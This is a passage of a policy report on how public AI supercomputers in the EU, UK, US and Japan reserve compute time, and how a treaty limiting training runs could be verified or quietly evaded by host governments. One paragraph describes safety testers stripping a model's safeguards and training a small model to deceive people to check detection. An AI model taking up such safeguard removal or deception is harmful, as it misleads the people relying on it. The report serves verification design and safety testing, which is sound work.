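The main strategic project is Destination Earth, an EU program that builds detailed simulations of the planet to predict extreme weather and the effects of climate change. Under EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 65/2024* (2024), it gets 5 per cent of EuroHPC's time on five machines, free and without a call for proposals, until the end of 2026. It can also use the other 5 per cent kept for strategic projects until another strategic project needs it. In October 2026 EuroHPC JU's *Documents* page listed a new decision that covers 2027 and 2028.

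Outside scientific reviewers took no part in this decision. EuroHPC's executive director considered whether the request was relevant, the European Commission confirmed that the project was strategic, and the director then assessed it on technical criteria. Finally, the Governing Board endorsed the assessment.

Destination Earth used about 4.2 million node-hours on GPU nodes between 2023 and 2025, according to EuroHPC figures in a presentation at ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre. At four GPUs per node, that is nearly 17 million GPU-hours, almost twice the award to EuroLingua-GPT. Flood forecasts are not dangerous, but if the Commission decided that a European language model was strategic, its developers could use the same route and avoid scientific review.

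When the EU asks, EuroHPC's executive director must also give direct access to its computers for crisis services and for work that the EU considers essential for its security and defence. HPCwire's *Destination Earth Takes Form as EuroHPC's Flagship Workload* (2023) describes a single 10 per cent reserve for both strategic projects and emergencies, but the founding regulation sets no ceiling on emergency or defence use and leaves the practical conditions to the Governing Board.

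The founding regulation required the use of EuroHPC machines to "focus on civilian applications", with an exception for this direct access. The January 2026 amendment removed that phrase and added security to the needs that EuroHPC's technology should serve. Individual operators can still ban military work, as Discoverer does, but negotiators of a compute agreement could no longer assume that EU law keeps these machines mainly civilian.

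EuroHPC has an unusually good system for tracking the use of its computing time. Each operator must have a certified procedure for auditing users' access time, and must send the Governing Board an audit report and data on the past year's use by 31 January. Finland's operator therefore already reports on its machine to a board that includes other countries. None of the other three programs comes as close to letting one state confirm what happens on another's computer.

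The founding regulation doesn't limit this reporting duty to the EU's share, though in practice the reports may cover national users in much less detail. The reports cover hours and costs, so they wouldn't show what a project trained, and an annual report would arrive too late to stop a training run. Rivals would also want more proof than the board's members, who are partners and co-own the machines.

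### Britain's reserved hours

According to the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, three bodies award time on Isambard-AI through its application routes: UKRI with the science ministry, Sovereign AI, and the University of Bristol, which makes small awards to its own academics. None of them publishes a full breakdown of how the machine's time is divided.

Sovereign AI, a £500 million UK government effort to support British AI companies, offers "a small number of strategically significant AI companies" up to a million GPU-hours each. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* describes this as dedicated access, separate from the merit-based calls. The government compares the unit to a venture capital firm, so it probably chooses companies more as an investor would than as a scientific reviewer would.

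One of the first companies Sovereign AI chose was Cosine, a London start-up that makes AI coding tools. Tarre (2026), in *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push*, reports that Cosine received 500,000 GPU-hours to train a coding model, and that Sovereign AI's venture arm secured an option to join its next funding round. The government could profit from a model trained with computing that it awarded. That is a reasonable way to get a return for taxpayers, but the financial interest would make Sovereign AI a poor judge of whether a training run should go ahead under an international compute agreement.

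The public learned Cosine's name, how many hours it received and what they were for, which is more than EuroHPC's partners have revealed about some small firms' projects. At the usual rate, Cosine's award could supply 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP. A company with the full million hours could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the MIRI draft.

In June 2026, Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported over 200 applications in three months for a total of more than 67 million GPU-hours, which exceeds the 47.7 million that Isambard-AI could supply in a year. It announced a doubling of the compute time available to start-ups but did not give the number of hours before or after.

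The 2026 open call had 8 million GPU-hours, or about 17 per cent of the machine's total for the year. If Sovereign AI supported ten companies at the maximum, they would use another 10 million, or about 21 per cent. The remaining 62 per cent would cover smaller awards, earlier projects, government work, maintenance and idle time, but an outsider can't work out the proportions.

Some of that time is for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. The government promised the institute priority access to Isambard-AI when it launched in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Bristol centre's list of application routes doesn't include the institute, and the guidance for applicants doesn't give the number of hours it uses.

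Under the *AI open access call*, UKRI and the ministry may also pause an existing project's access to make room for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements". They promise as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling. The guidance doesn't define "high priority projects" or "urgent national requirements", or require them to tell the public why they paused a project.

A government using every chip on Isambard-AI could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over five days. Researchers would notice the interruption to their work, but they could not tell whether the cause was a secret training run, epidemic modelling or urgent maintenance. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take nearly eight weeks, and an interruption that long would be much harder to explain.

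### The Genesis Mission

The US Department of Energy contributes computing to NAIRR but also runs a separate program for national priorities, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The department hopes the program will double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade (McKenzie, 2025).

The executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) requires the energy secretary to set up and run the American Science and Security Platform. According to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, the platform will combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with secure cloud computing. It will also provide AI agents and foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) for different scientific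 fields.

The platform's users will include federal agencies, the national laboratories and outside collaborators. MeriTalk describes plans to vet all users to a high standard and to place "uniform and stringent" controls on outsiders' access to data. LawAI, a research institute that studies law and AI, explains that the platform must also follow rules on classified information and supply-chain security. These checks could be much stronger than NAIRR's, which rely mostly on declared affiliations. But like ABCI's export checks, they protect data and technology and don't limit what a project trains. If a project were classified, foreign inspectors might not learn that it existed.

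NAIRR's users apply with their own project ideas, while Genesis works on national objectives that the White House helps set. Each hour on a national laboratory's supercomputer can go to only one of the two programs, and the order doesn't set a share for either.

Before Genesis, the department typically awarded up to 60 per cent of the time on its leading open-science machines, such as Frontier, through a peer-reviewed competition called INCITE. If Genesis takes a large part of that time, outside scientists will review less of what the machines do. According to MeriTalk, the platform's annual reports include user numbers and research results, but they go to the president.

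### National models on ABCI

ABCI prioritizes public and strategic research, including sovereign AI, but the OECD's entry, *AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure 3.0 (ABCI 3.0)*, doesn't give the percentage of capacity for this work. It lists more than 60 projects on foundation models and related systems in ABCI's "Accelerated Use" program in May 2025. This program appears to be the discounted one whose users agree to publish project summaries. If so, the public can learn more about Japan's priority projects than about the projects of companies that pay full price.

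In August 2023 ABCI also began a program to support building large language models. Researchers from AIST and the Tokyo Institute of Technology used ABCI to develop the Swallow models by training existing models on more text to make them better at Japanese.

AIST was both an operator of the machine and a developer of the models, so under an agreement it would supply the evidence about its own training runs.

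The next table compares the main kinds of reserved time.

| Reserved time | Published amount | Who decides | Merit review | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC national shares | At least 50% of large machines and 65% of mid-sized ones | Host state and its partners | Varies by country | Varies by country |
| EuroHPC strategic projects | Up to 10% of the EU's share | Governing Board, after the Commission's opinion | Technical assessment only | Project, machines and percentage |
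| EuroHPC emergencies and defence | No ceiling in the founding regulation | Executive director, at the EU's request | None required | No specific duty to publish |
| UK Sovereign AI | Up to 1 million GPU-hours per company | Sovereign AI | Resembles an investment decision | Some companies, hours and purposes |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | UK government | Outside the open calls | No regular account of hours |
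| US Genesis Mission | None | Energy Department, with White House leadership | No general rule in the order | Annual reports go to the president |
| ABCI priority projects | None | AIST, with funding from METI | Depends on the program | Project summaries under the discount |

### Good reasons to reserve time

Emergency services can't wait four months for scientific review when they need a flood forecast. National shares are also fair, because the host states and their partners pay at least half the cost of EuroHPC's machines. Few governments would build such computers if they couldn't use them for their own needs.

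The case for reserving compute time is particularly strong for safety testing. A developer may give testers only a few weeks with a model before releasing it, while the UK's open call took at least five weeks after its closing date to make awards. Applicants to that call also reviewed one another's proposals, and some might work for the developer's competitors, who shouldn't read about an unreleased model's weaknesses. A government would also be less independent if it ran all its tests on the developer's computers.

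Safety tests can look like the misuse they are meant to prevent. Testers may fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards, because someone who stole the model could do the same. They may also train a small model to deceive people, then check whether they can detect the deception. Inspectors who saw only the code might think they had found a violation. An agreement would need an explicit exemption for safety testing, with a limit on its size so that a state couldn't use it for ordinary development.

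The limit could be fairly low. DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU-hours for all of R1's post-training, and many tests need far less. An agreement could give each country's testing institute 250,000 GPU-hours a year on H100-class chips, which is about half a per cent of Isambard-AI's time. Even with efficient 8-bit arithmetic, that would allow about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the level the MIRI draft bans. The institute could then keep the details of its tests secret, provided inspectors could confirm that it had no other computing power and hadn't saved up hours from earlier years to continue the same run.

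States could also test models together. EuroHPC's Governing Board can already grant computing time to international organisations when this is justified and in the EU's interests, so a joint testing body could use EuroHPC's machines before it has its own supercomputer.

### Counting the whole machine

To confirm that a testing institute had stayed within its limit, inspectors would need to know how the rest of the machine's chip-hours were used. The operator could report the chip-hours for every category, including national projects, paid use, emergencies, maintenance and idle time. The total should equal the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the year. A government could keep the purpose of a small category secret, because the category's chip-hours would limit how much training could be done under it.

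This wouldn't work for a category as large as the national half of a 25,000-chip AI Factory, which could be used for a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors would also need the size and duration of the largest jobs there, and a way to tell whether several jobs had trained the same model. If the state refused to provide these for its own projects, detailed reports on the open-call projects would be of little use to the agreement.

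## What the host state controls and user vetting cannot check

An international agreement would bind the state that hosts a public computer, but the computer's access rules cover only its users. The host state can rewrite those rules, waive them for its own projects, take over the machine or order the staff to keep quiet. A foreign government could trust the vetting of every user and still not know whether the host itself was training a model the agreement forbids.

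Nothing suggests that the US, the UK, Japan or any EU country plans to misuse a research computer in this way. But an agreement would have to reassure governments that suspect one another.

### A promise to the operator

CINECA, the Italian consortium that runs Leonardo, requires users to use its machines only for the purposes for which it opened their accounts (CINECA, 2024). Users owe this duty to CINECA, and other governments have no rights under it. If the Italian government wanted to train a model, CINECA could open an account for that purpose.

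Operators can change what users promise, in LUMI's case with two weeks' notice. Governments can also change the rules that operators work under. The EU did so twice within a month, and neither change needed the consent of any operator or user. On 19 December 2025, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2025) amended several EU funding programs, including those that pay for EuroHPC's machines, to encourage defence-related investment. On 16 January 2026, the Council adopted the amendment that dropped the civilian focus from EuroHPC's rules, and it took effect four days later.

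Under an agreement, the host state would also make a promise to other states, which would want to check that it was kept. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process that lets member states assess each other's compliance. Satellites and spies can reveal a large data centre or its power supply, but Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't reliably learn the details of one another's computing this way, so the host has to supply evidence. Its files on users are poor evidence of its own conduct because the host or its operators wrote them. Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious work.

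### What each government could do

In the US, the government's power over a supercomputer depends on who owns it. The Energy Department owns Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which houses Frontier, and pays a contractor to run the lab. The department could give Frontier different work as an ordinary management decision. Universities normally own the equipment they buy with federal grants, but they have to use it for the approved purpose. The government's main power to compel private companies has been the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to renew periodically. Presidents have used it to make firms put defence orders ahead of other customers. The government could also classify a project, so that staff who revealed it would risk prison.

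The British government's influence over Isambard-AI comes mainly from funding. Equipment bought with a standard UKRI grant usually belongs to the university, although Isambard-AI may have its own terms. Under the Higher Education and Research Act 2017, ministers can attach conditions to UKRI's funding and direct how it spends the money. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives them a much stronger power to requisition property in a serious emergency. Emergency regulations need Parliament's approval and lapse after 30 days, so the government would have to replace them at least twice to keep the machine for three months. It could avoid the publicity of seeking that approval by relying on UKRI's existing right to pause projects for "urgent national requirements". The Official Secrets Act 1989 could then deter contractors who knew the real reason for the pause from disclosing it.

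Japan's constitution has no general emergency clause, but the economy ministry wouldn't need one to get time on ABCI. The economy minister appoints the head of AIST, the public agency that owns the machine, and sets the agency's long-term goals. AIST Solutions can already cancel a group's access without explaining why. If the ministry's project involved designated defence secrets, a 2013 law would allow prison sentences of up to ten years for leaking them.

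In Finland, the state owns 70 per cent of CSC, the company that runs LUMI, and universities and colleges own the rest. The government and the president can together declare an emergency, as they did in March 2020. This allows the government to take on wider powers, but parliament reviews its decrees. EU law leaves national security to each member state. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also lets a state withhold information if it considers disclosure harmful to its essential security interests. Finland could cite this article to refuse to answer questions, even from its EuroHPC partners.

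The formal emergency powers would be a poor choice for a secret diversion, because governments mostly have to invoke them in public. Ownership, funding and secrecy laws are more useful and need no declared emergency. An agreement that required states to report only emergency takeovers would miss a diversion made under these laws.

### Who can act alone on a EuroHPC machine

EuroHPC spreads control more widely than the other three programs. The Joint Undertaking owns the largest machines outright and, according to a European Parliament summary of the 2024 amendment, the AI-optimised ones too. It co-owns mid-range machines with the states that help pay for them. But a national operator runs each machine, on the host state's territory.

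EuroHPC's founding regulation gives the European Commission half the votes on the Governing Board and requires it to cast them as a block. The participating states share the other half. With 38 states voting equally, each has about 1.3 per cent of the total.

| Decision | Who makes it | Can one member act alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Access rules for the EU's share | Commission plus at least half of the states' votes | No, but the Commission can block a change |
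| Emergency, security or defence access | Executive director, when the EU asks | The EU can; a state can't |
| Use of a national share | The state that holds it | Yes |
| Sale or transfer of a machine | 75 per cent of votes, with the states' votes weighted by contribution | No |
| Daily operation | The host's national operator | In practice, yes |

If one country pays the entire national half of a machine's cost, it and the Commission have equal votes on a sale, so neither can approve one without the other. If several countries share that half, a sale needs approval from the Commission and from states that together provide at least half of the national contributions.

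A host state acting alone can't lawfully take the EU's computing time or sell the machine. But it can decide how to use its own share, and its operator controls the building and has the administrators' passwords. If the government told the operator to use the whole machine for a secret project, the other owners would have to rely on the courts and diplomacy to get it back.

Joint ownership also tends to end while a machine is still useful. EuroHPC's share of a mid-range machine passes to the operator once the machine has fully depreciated, which takes five years under EuroHPC's draft contract. The largest machines and the AI-optimised ones can pass to the operator from five years after their acceptance test. A state can also leave EuroHPC with six months' notice.

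### Pressure from foreign suppliers

The main machines in Britain, Japan and the EU use chips from Nvidia or AMD, both American companies, so the US government can restrict the host states' access to new chips, spare parts, software and technical support.

The US government used this power against a public supercomputer in February 2015, when the Commerce Department restricted exports to four Chinese supercomputing institutions. One was the Guangzhou centre that housed Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer. The department said it believed that Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine were being used for "nuclear explosive activities". Intel then couldn't get a licence to supply chips for a planned upgrade, so China designed its own accelerators, and by 2018 the upgraded machine was almost twice as fast. The controls delayed the upgrade but didn't stop the existing computer from running. Better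 vetting of Guangzhou's users probably wouldn't have helped, because the US government distrusted the state behind the machine.

Friendly countries can face restrictions too. In January 2025, the US published a rule that would have let 18 allies buy advanced AI chips fairly freely and set quotas for most other countries. Of the six countries that *Summary of the 13 selected EuroHPC AI Factories* lists in the LUMI AI Factory, Finland, Denmark and Norway were among the 18, but Czechia, Estonia and Poland were not. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with its main requirements, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. If the rule had survived, a large order for PIAST, the Polish AI supercomputer whose tender EuroHPC JU approved in 2026, would probably have counted against an American quota.

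An agreement could use this dependence by making future chip supplies conditional on inspections. But this would do little to stop a three-month diversion, because the chips would already be installed and most would keep working without new parts or software updates. It would also be least effective against the US, the government with the most AI computing. Other countries do have some leverage over the US, since factories in Taiwan make most advanced American chips and South Korean companies supply much of their memory.

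Suppliers can also be witnesses. The American company HPE, for example, built both Isambard-AI and ABCI 3.0. A supplier's engineers may notice if they suddenly can't enter the machine room, but they normally maintain the hardware and don't need to know what it's computing.

### A three-month diversion

If a government secretly took over all of Isambard-AI for three months, the machine could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 17 times the level at which the MIRI draft would ban a training run. One of the largest AI Factories, with 25,000 H100-class chips, could perform 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time.

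Public machines have many more witnesses than a closed military or company data centre. Isambard-AI's users would notice the takeover first, because their computing jobs would stop. The government would need a cover story, but it could plausibly cite a public emergency. In March 2020, the White House, the US Energy Department and IBM launched a consortium that gave coronavirus researchers quick access to government and company supercomputers.

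Users would be much less likely to notice a slower diversion. A quarter of the chips running for a year could do as much computing as the whole machine in three months. Users would see longer queues, which are common on a popular machine.

Outside reviewers would be little help in either case, because the government wouldn't send them a proposal. At most, they might learn months later that projects they had approved never received their compute hours.

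University staff could find out more easily, because someone has to clear the other jobs from the machine and administrators can see when one account is using thousands of chips. Most don't work for the government, and some would probably object or talk to a journalist. Keeping them quiet for three months would be harder than keeping staff quiet at a military laboratory, where people expect secrecy.

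But the government could limit how many people knew. Under the FRIDGE project, Bristol can isolate part of Isambard-AI and hand control of it to King's College London. A government team could take over the machine in the same way, and Bristol's staff might see only that the chips were busy. An agreement could make this riskier for the government by giving staff a protected way to report suspicions to foreign inspectors.

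Public records would probably reveal a diversion only after it had ended. EuroHPC JU publishes its board's decisions, including a November 2026 approval of projects for Extreme Scale access. The EU's law on public access to documents also applies to its files, with exceptions for defence and public security. These records mostly cover projects that went through the normal process. A full account of the hours used would be more revealing, but the UK does not publish one. Diverting all of Isambard-AI for three months would use 11.8 million GPU-hours, more than the UK offered in its 2026 open call, so the government would have to leave a large gap in the account or invent projects to fill it.

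Multinational ownership is the most promising safeguard, because the other owners have legal rights as well as a reason to complain. All six countries in the LUMI AI Factory would notice if their computing time disappeared. EuroHPC JU's *Hosting Agreement* (2022), a draft contract for mid-range machines, requires operators to keep auditable records of use. EuroHPC staff can visit the site only to check compliance with the contract, but they can bring outside experts, who could in principle include treaty inspectors. EuroHPC JU has since approved a separate model contract for AI-optimised machines, which may differ in some details.

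The draft contract would work too slowly to stop a three-month diversion. EuroHPC must give seven days' notice of a visit, which is enough time for the host to save a partly trained model and bring the ordinary users back, though it would also have to falsify the records. If EuroHPC sent a formal complaint a week after the takeover, the operator would have ten days to reply, then ten more after a reminder. EuroHPC would have to allow another ten days for comments before cutting its payments, and 30 days before enforcing a claim for compensation for delays. It could normally terminate the contract only if the operator had failed to fix a serious breach within 60 days of written notice, which would be day 67 of the diversion. Even then, unless both sides agreed otherwise, termination would take effect only when the machine left the building.

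The financial penalties might not deter a government either. The draft caps the standard compensation for delays at €1 million a year, about 0.25% of LUMI-AI's price. An operator that deliberately broke the contract would owe the full loss, but it might argue that a government order was beyond its control and excused the breach. EuroHPC could take the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice, where a judgment often takes more than a year, although judges can order interim measures sooner.

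The host may be able to get a large amount of computing without breaking the contract. If one country pays for the whole national half of a machine, as Germany does for JUPITER, it can get as much computing from six months of that half as from three months of the entire machine, without taking any time from the EU's users. EuroHPC can audit how the machine is used, but an audit of hours would show only that Germany had used its own share. The partners' rights protect their own computing time much better than they protect anyone from what the host does with the rest.

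If the EU joined an agreement as a single party, China or the US would probably regard EuroHPC's board as one side checking itself.

These witnesses make a public machine a bad place for a secret training run. A government that wanted to cheat would probably choose a closed data centre if it had one large enough. But the witnesses are much better at noticing that something is wrong than at establishing what the machine is computing, and the parties to an agreement would need to know what it is computing in time to stop the run.

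### The comparison with nuclear accounting

Nuclear safeguards already combine national records with outside inspection. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must keep a national system of accounts for their nuclear material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) use these accounts to decide what to check, which saves them a great deal of work. They also take their own measurements and use seals and cameras, because a government that diverted material could also falsify its accounts.

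The European nuclear system closely resembles EuroHPC. Under the Euratom treaty of 1957, the European Atomic Energy Community legally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its member states' civil programs, and the European Commission has its own nuclear inspectors. Joint ownership and regional inspectors made the IAEA's work easier, but the IAEA still inspects nuclear sites in EU countries.

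The access programs' records of projects and chip-hours could serve as national accounts for computing, but inspectors would have to check them faster than they check plutonium accounts. A late inspection can still reveal that plutonium is missing, but a secret training run leaves every chip in its rack. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of unirradiated plutonium within about a month, while Isambard-AI could pass the MIRI draft's limit in a little over five days. Inspectors would therefore need to be present during the run or have equipment that records the chips' activity and that the host can't alter.

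## EU AI gigafactories and public support for frontier training

The EU plans to support seven "AI gigafactories", data centres several times larger than its biggest AI Factories. Consortia led by private companies will build and run them, and governments will buy part of their computing time. Their main purpose is to develop and run frontier models, the work an international agreement would restrict. EuroHPC has not yet selected a consortium, but its tender documents set out most of the terms of access.

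### How a gigafactory differs from an AI Factory

The AI Factories mainly suit mid-range models. In its January 2026 amendment to EuroHPC's rules, the Council of the European Union defined a gigafactory as a facility that can handle the whole life of "very large AI models", from development to serving users at scale. The Council expected the next frontier models to need at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI Factories have. A month earlier, members of the European Parliament had voted for a definition that required at least 100,000 processors (*European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)*, 2025), but the Council left that number out.

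EuroHPC therefore set the minimum sizes itself, in its *Tender Specifications* (2026). It took Germany's JUPITER, which has the capacity of about 24,000 H100s, as the most powerful AI Factory and set the minimums as multiples of that capacity.

| | AI Factory | Medium gigafactory | Large gigafactory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 19 | 4 | 3 |
| Chips, in H100-equivalents | About 25,000 at the largest | At least 25,000, rising to 75,000 | At least 40,000, rising to 100,000 |
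| Power for the computers at full size | Varies by site | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
| Most the EU will pay per site | About half the price of the largest machines | €500 million | €1 billion |
| Who owns the computers | EuroHPC, alone or with states | The consortium | The consortium |

These are minimums, and the winning sites could be much larger because a bid for a large site earns extra points for every chip up to 200,000. EuroHPC JU estimates that one gigafactory costs €4–5 billion or more, over ten times the price of the LUMI-AI supercomputer.

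### A slow start to the bidding

All the national delegations voted for the amendment on 16 January 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026). EuroHPC had hoped to open the call in February but only opened it on 30 July, with bids due on 12 November. In late October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had arrived and that the deadline had moved to 3 December.

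On 5 November EuroHPC extended the deadline for medium sites again, to 4 February 2027, but kept the deadline for large sites at 3 December. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that some governments needed the extra time to finish their budget procedures and commit money.

The lack of bids in October is weak evidence that companies aren't interested, since bidders still had three weeks left and nothing to gain by submitting early. National budgets look like the bigger obstacle, because a bid is eligible only if the host country has formally promised its share of the funding. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton announced a joint bid in mid-November.

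EuroHPC planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and expected them to start operating within 18 months (EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026)). The February deadline will make that hard for the medium sites.

### What the public money buys

The amended regulation let EuroHPC support a gigafactory either by paying for some of the equipment and owning that part, or by promising to buy computing time. The call uses only the second option, so governments will be large customers of the gigafactories without owning any of the chips.

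The EU's purchases can't exceed 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and the states involved must at least match them. The EU and the states together would normally cover up to about a third of that cost, while the consortium pays for everything else, including the buildings and the electricity. So far the EU has committed €1 billion across all seven sites. Another €4 billion depends on its budget for 2028–2034.

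The 17 per cent limit may also keep some sites from getting the full amount. The EU could spend its full €1 billion on a large site only if the site's computing equipment cost at least €5.9 billion, which is more than EuroHPC's basic estimate for an entire gigafactory.

Paying for a third of the equipment buys less than a third of the GPU-hours, because the price of an hour also has to cover power, staff and profit. In the first phase, the EU and the host states would spend €400 million on a large site over five years. If an hour on an H100-equivalent cost €2, they would get 40 million GPU-hours a year, or 11 per cent of the site's capacity. That is a little less than Isambard-AI's total capacity.

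Governments will receive this time as services. At large sites, 60 per cent will initially be access to chips and managed tools for developing models, and 40 per cent will be access to ready-made models that a public office or small firm can use without AI specialists. The contract also requires the operator to try, when governments ask, to give them one undivided block of chips for very large jobs, such as training a large foundation model.

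EuroHPC's Governing Board will set the conditions for the EU's share. Users must be in the EU or in a country associated with one of three EU funding programs. Access will be free for public bodies, for small and growing companies working on their own innovation, and for companies doing EU-funded research. The board will write separate rules for strategic and security projects. According to an earlier set of answers from EuroHPC JU, each state decides how to use the hours it buys.

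### Checks on customers and owners

The consortium can sell the remaining compute time to customers anywhere in the world. EuroHPC expects some sites to depend at first on a few "anchor customers", which could include the big American cloud companies. An anchor customer can run its own block of chips and sell services that use them, and it doesn't have to follow the gigafactory's rules on keeping data and operations under European control.

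However, the operator must screen access requests for the entire site, and EuroHPC JU states that this includes capacity managed by cloud companies, "without exception". If a proposed deal with a foreign organisation might threaten the EU's security or strategic interests, it needs approval from a public governance body made up of the Commission and the states that fund the site. This body will also monitor what types of users the site has.

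The governance body would be a useful starting point for an international agreement because it gives other governments a say over paying customers, which neither ABCI's standard contract nor NAIRR's donated cloud services do. But it will look for foreign threats to the EU, so a European company training a model that could help someone make a biological weapon wouldn't need its approval. The tender also doesn't require the operator to ask any customer how large or capable its model will be.

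The ownership checks are much stricter than anything AI Factory users face, but they apply to the companies that build and run the site. Each consortium must have a Coordinator under European control. EuroHPC's broad definition of control includes veto rights, influence over the board, financial or commercial dependence, and majority ownership through any number of holding companies. The Coordinator declares its owners, and an EU validation service checks the declaration against documents. The result is normally valid for 36 months, but the Coordinator must report any change at once, and a foreign takeover can end the contract.

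Other members of a consortium can come from eligible countries, which include the US, the UK, India and the United Arab Emirates but not China. Nscale, a British company, can therefore join the Nordic-Baltic bid, but not as its Coordinator. An agreement could apply the same ownership test to large customers, which would stop foreign companies from getting access by registering a local subsidiary.

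Two other rules would make an inspector's job harder. At gigafactories, the yearly audit report to EuroHPC's board only has to cover the EU's computing time. If the EU paid for half of the 11 per cent in the example above, the board could receive a careful account of about a twentieth of the site and nothing on the rest.

The tender also requires operators to keep their logs in the EU and protect them from unauthorised access by other countries. American or Chinese inspectors would need those logs. Because the rule covers only unauthorised access, a treaty could permit them to see the logs. But anchor customers keep their own records, possibly under American law, so inspectors might need permission under two legal systems to account for the chips in one building.

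### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

EuroHPC already offers public compute for frontier models through its Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a 2026 competition. The prize is up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's capacity for a year, or as much as 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, the whole prize would be enough to train a model with nearly 400 billion parameters, more than five times as many as Switzerland's Apertus, on almost 8 trillion tokens. The EU would then be giving away the compute for a run above 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold at which its own AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The Act allows such runs and imposes duties on the models' developers. Providing the compute would, however, conflict with a treaty that banned runs of that size.

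The amended regulation gives competitions like this a firmer legal basis. The EU can use its computing time on AI Factories or gigafactories to give free access to European projects that develop "open-frontier AI models", and states can add some of their own. EuroHPC must choose the projects through an EU-wide competition. The developers must make the models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe.

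Future prizes could be much larger. If the EU held 17 per cent of the computing time on a full-size large gigafactory, it could supply 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, about twelve times the highest estimate for the current prize. It could give all that compute to one project, whose results would be public and could not be withdrawn.

### A year of training at one site

The figures below use the same rate as for the smaller awards, 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per H100-hour. They assume the site works on a single training run without interruption, which a commercial operator would rarely allow.

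| Site | H100-equivalents | FLOP per year | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, at opening | 25,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| Large, at opening | 40,000 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 18 hours | 7 days | 73 days |
| Medium, full size | 75,000 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 9 hours | 4 days | 39 days |
| Large, full size | 100,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

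Every site could pass the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP within two weeks of opening, and the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the California and New York laws within four months. The smallest site could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft would ban a training run, in little more than a day. A customer using a tenth of a full-size large site could pass 10²⁵ FLOP in a month.

The gigafactories still wouldn't catch up with the leading American companies. With the chips it has at opening, a large site would need about two years to match GPT-6 Astra's training run, and the frontier will probably have moved well beyond that by then.

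The estimates also depend on how EuroHPC defines an H100-equivalent. Its index combines a chip's speed in 32-bit, 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic with the speed of its memory. Newer chips score well because they are very fast at low precision, which is more useful for running models than for training them. Nvidia's B200 counts as 3.2 H100s, although it is only about 2.3 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. A site that reached 100,000 H100-equivalents with B200s could therefore perform about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year in 16-bit, nearly 30 per cent less than the figure in the table.

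This is a sensible way to compare bids, but an agreement would need its own definition. For example, the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities would allow five B200s under EuroHPC's index, and about seven if the agreement counted only 16-bit speed.

### Arguments over the gigafactories

The European Commission argues that Europe can't rely on others for such an important technology. The EU depends on other countries for over 80 per cent of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, called access to computing on this scale "a strategic necessity", quoted in w.media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment*. *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection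 Process* (2026), a letter from the European AI Forum on behalf of more than 3,000 AI companies, supports the plan and asks EuroHPC to make sure the selection favours European sovereignty.

The 80 per cent figure is a good argument for European suppliers in general, but it doesn't show that Europe needs to train frontier models. Most of that dependence is on things like cloud services, software and chips, which a new model wouldn't replace.

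The plan does least for independence in chips. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) pointed out in July that the chips would still be American. All 11 systems that EuroHPC lists as examples in its performance index come from Nvidia, AMD or Google. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help consortia get hardware, according to CDE Almería (2026), but these letters wouldn't override a US export ban. Bidders must plan to run European software within four years of opening, but European chips are optional.

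Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) questions whether there will be enough European demand. If there isn't, the sites will need the large American cloud companies, whose dominance the EU aims to reduce, as customers. To limit this, the tender requires each bidder to explain how it will bring in more European customers over time. That plan could easily fail if the customers don't exist, and by then the site would depend on revenue from its anchor tenants.

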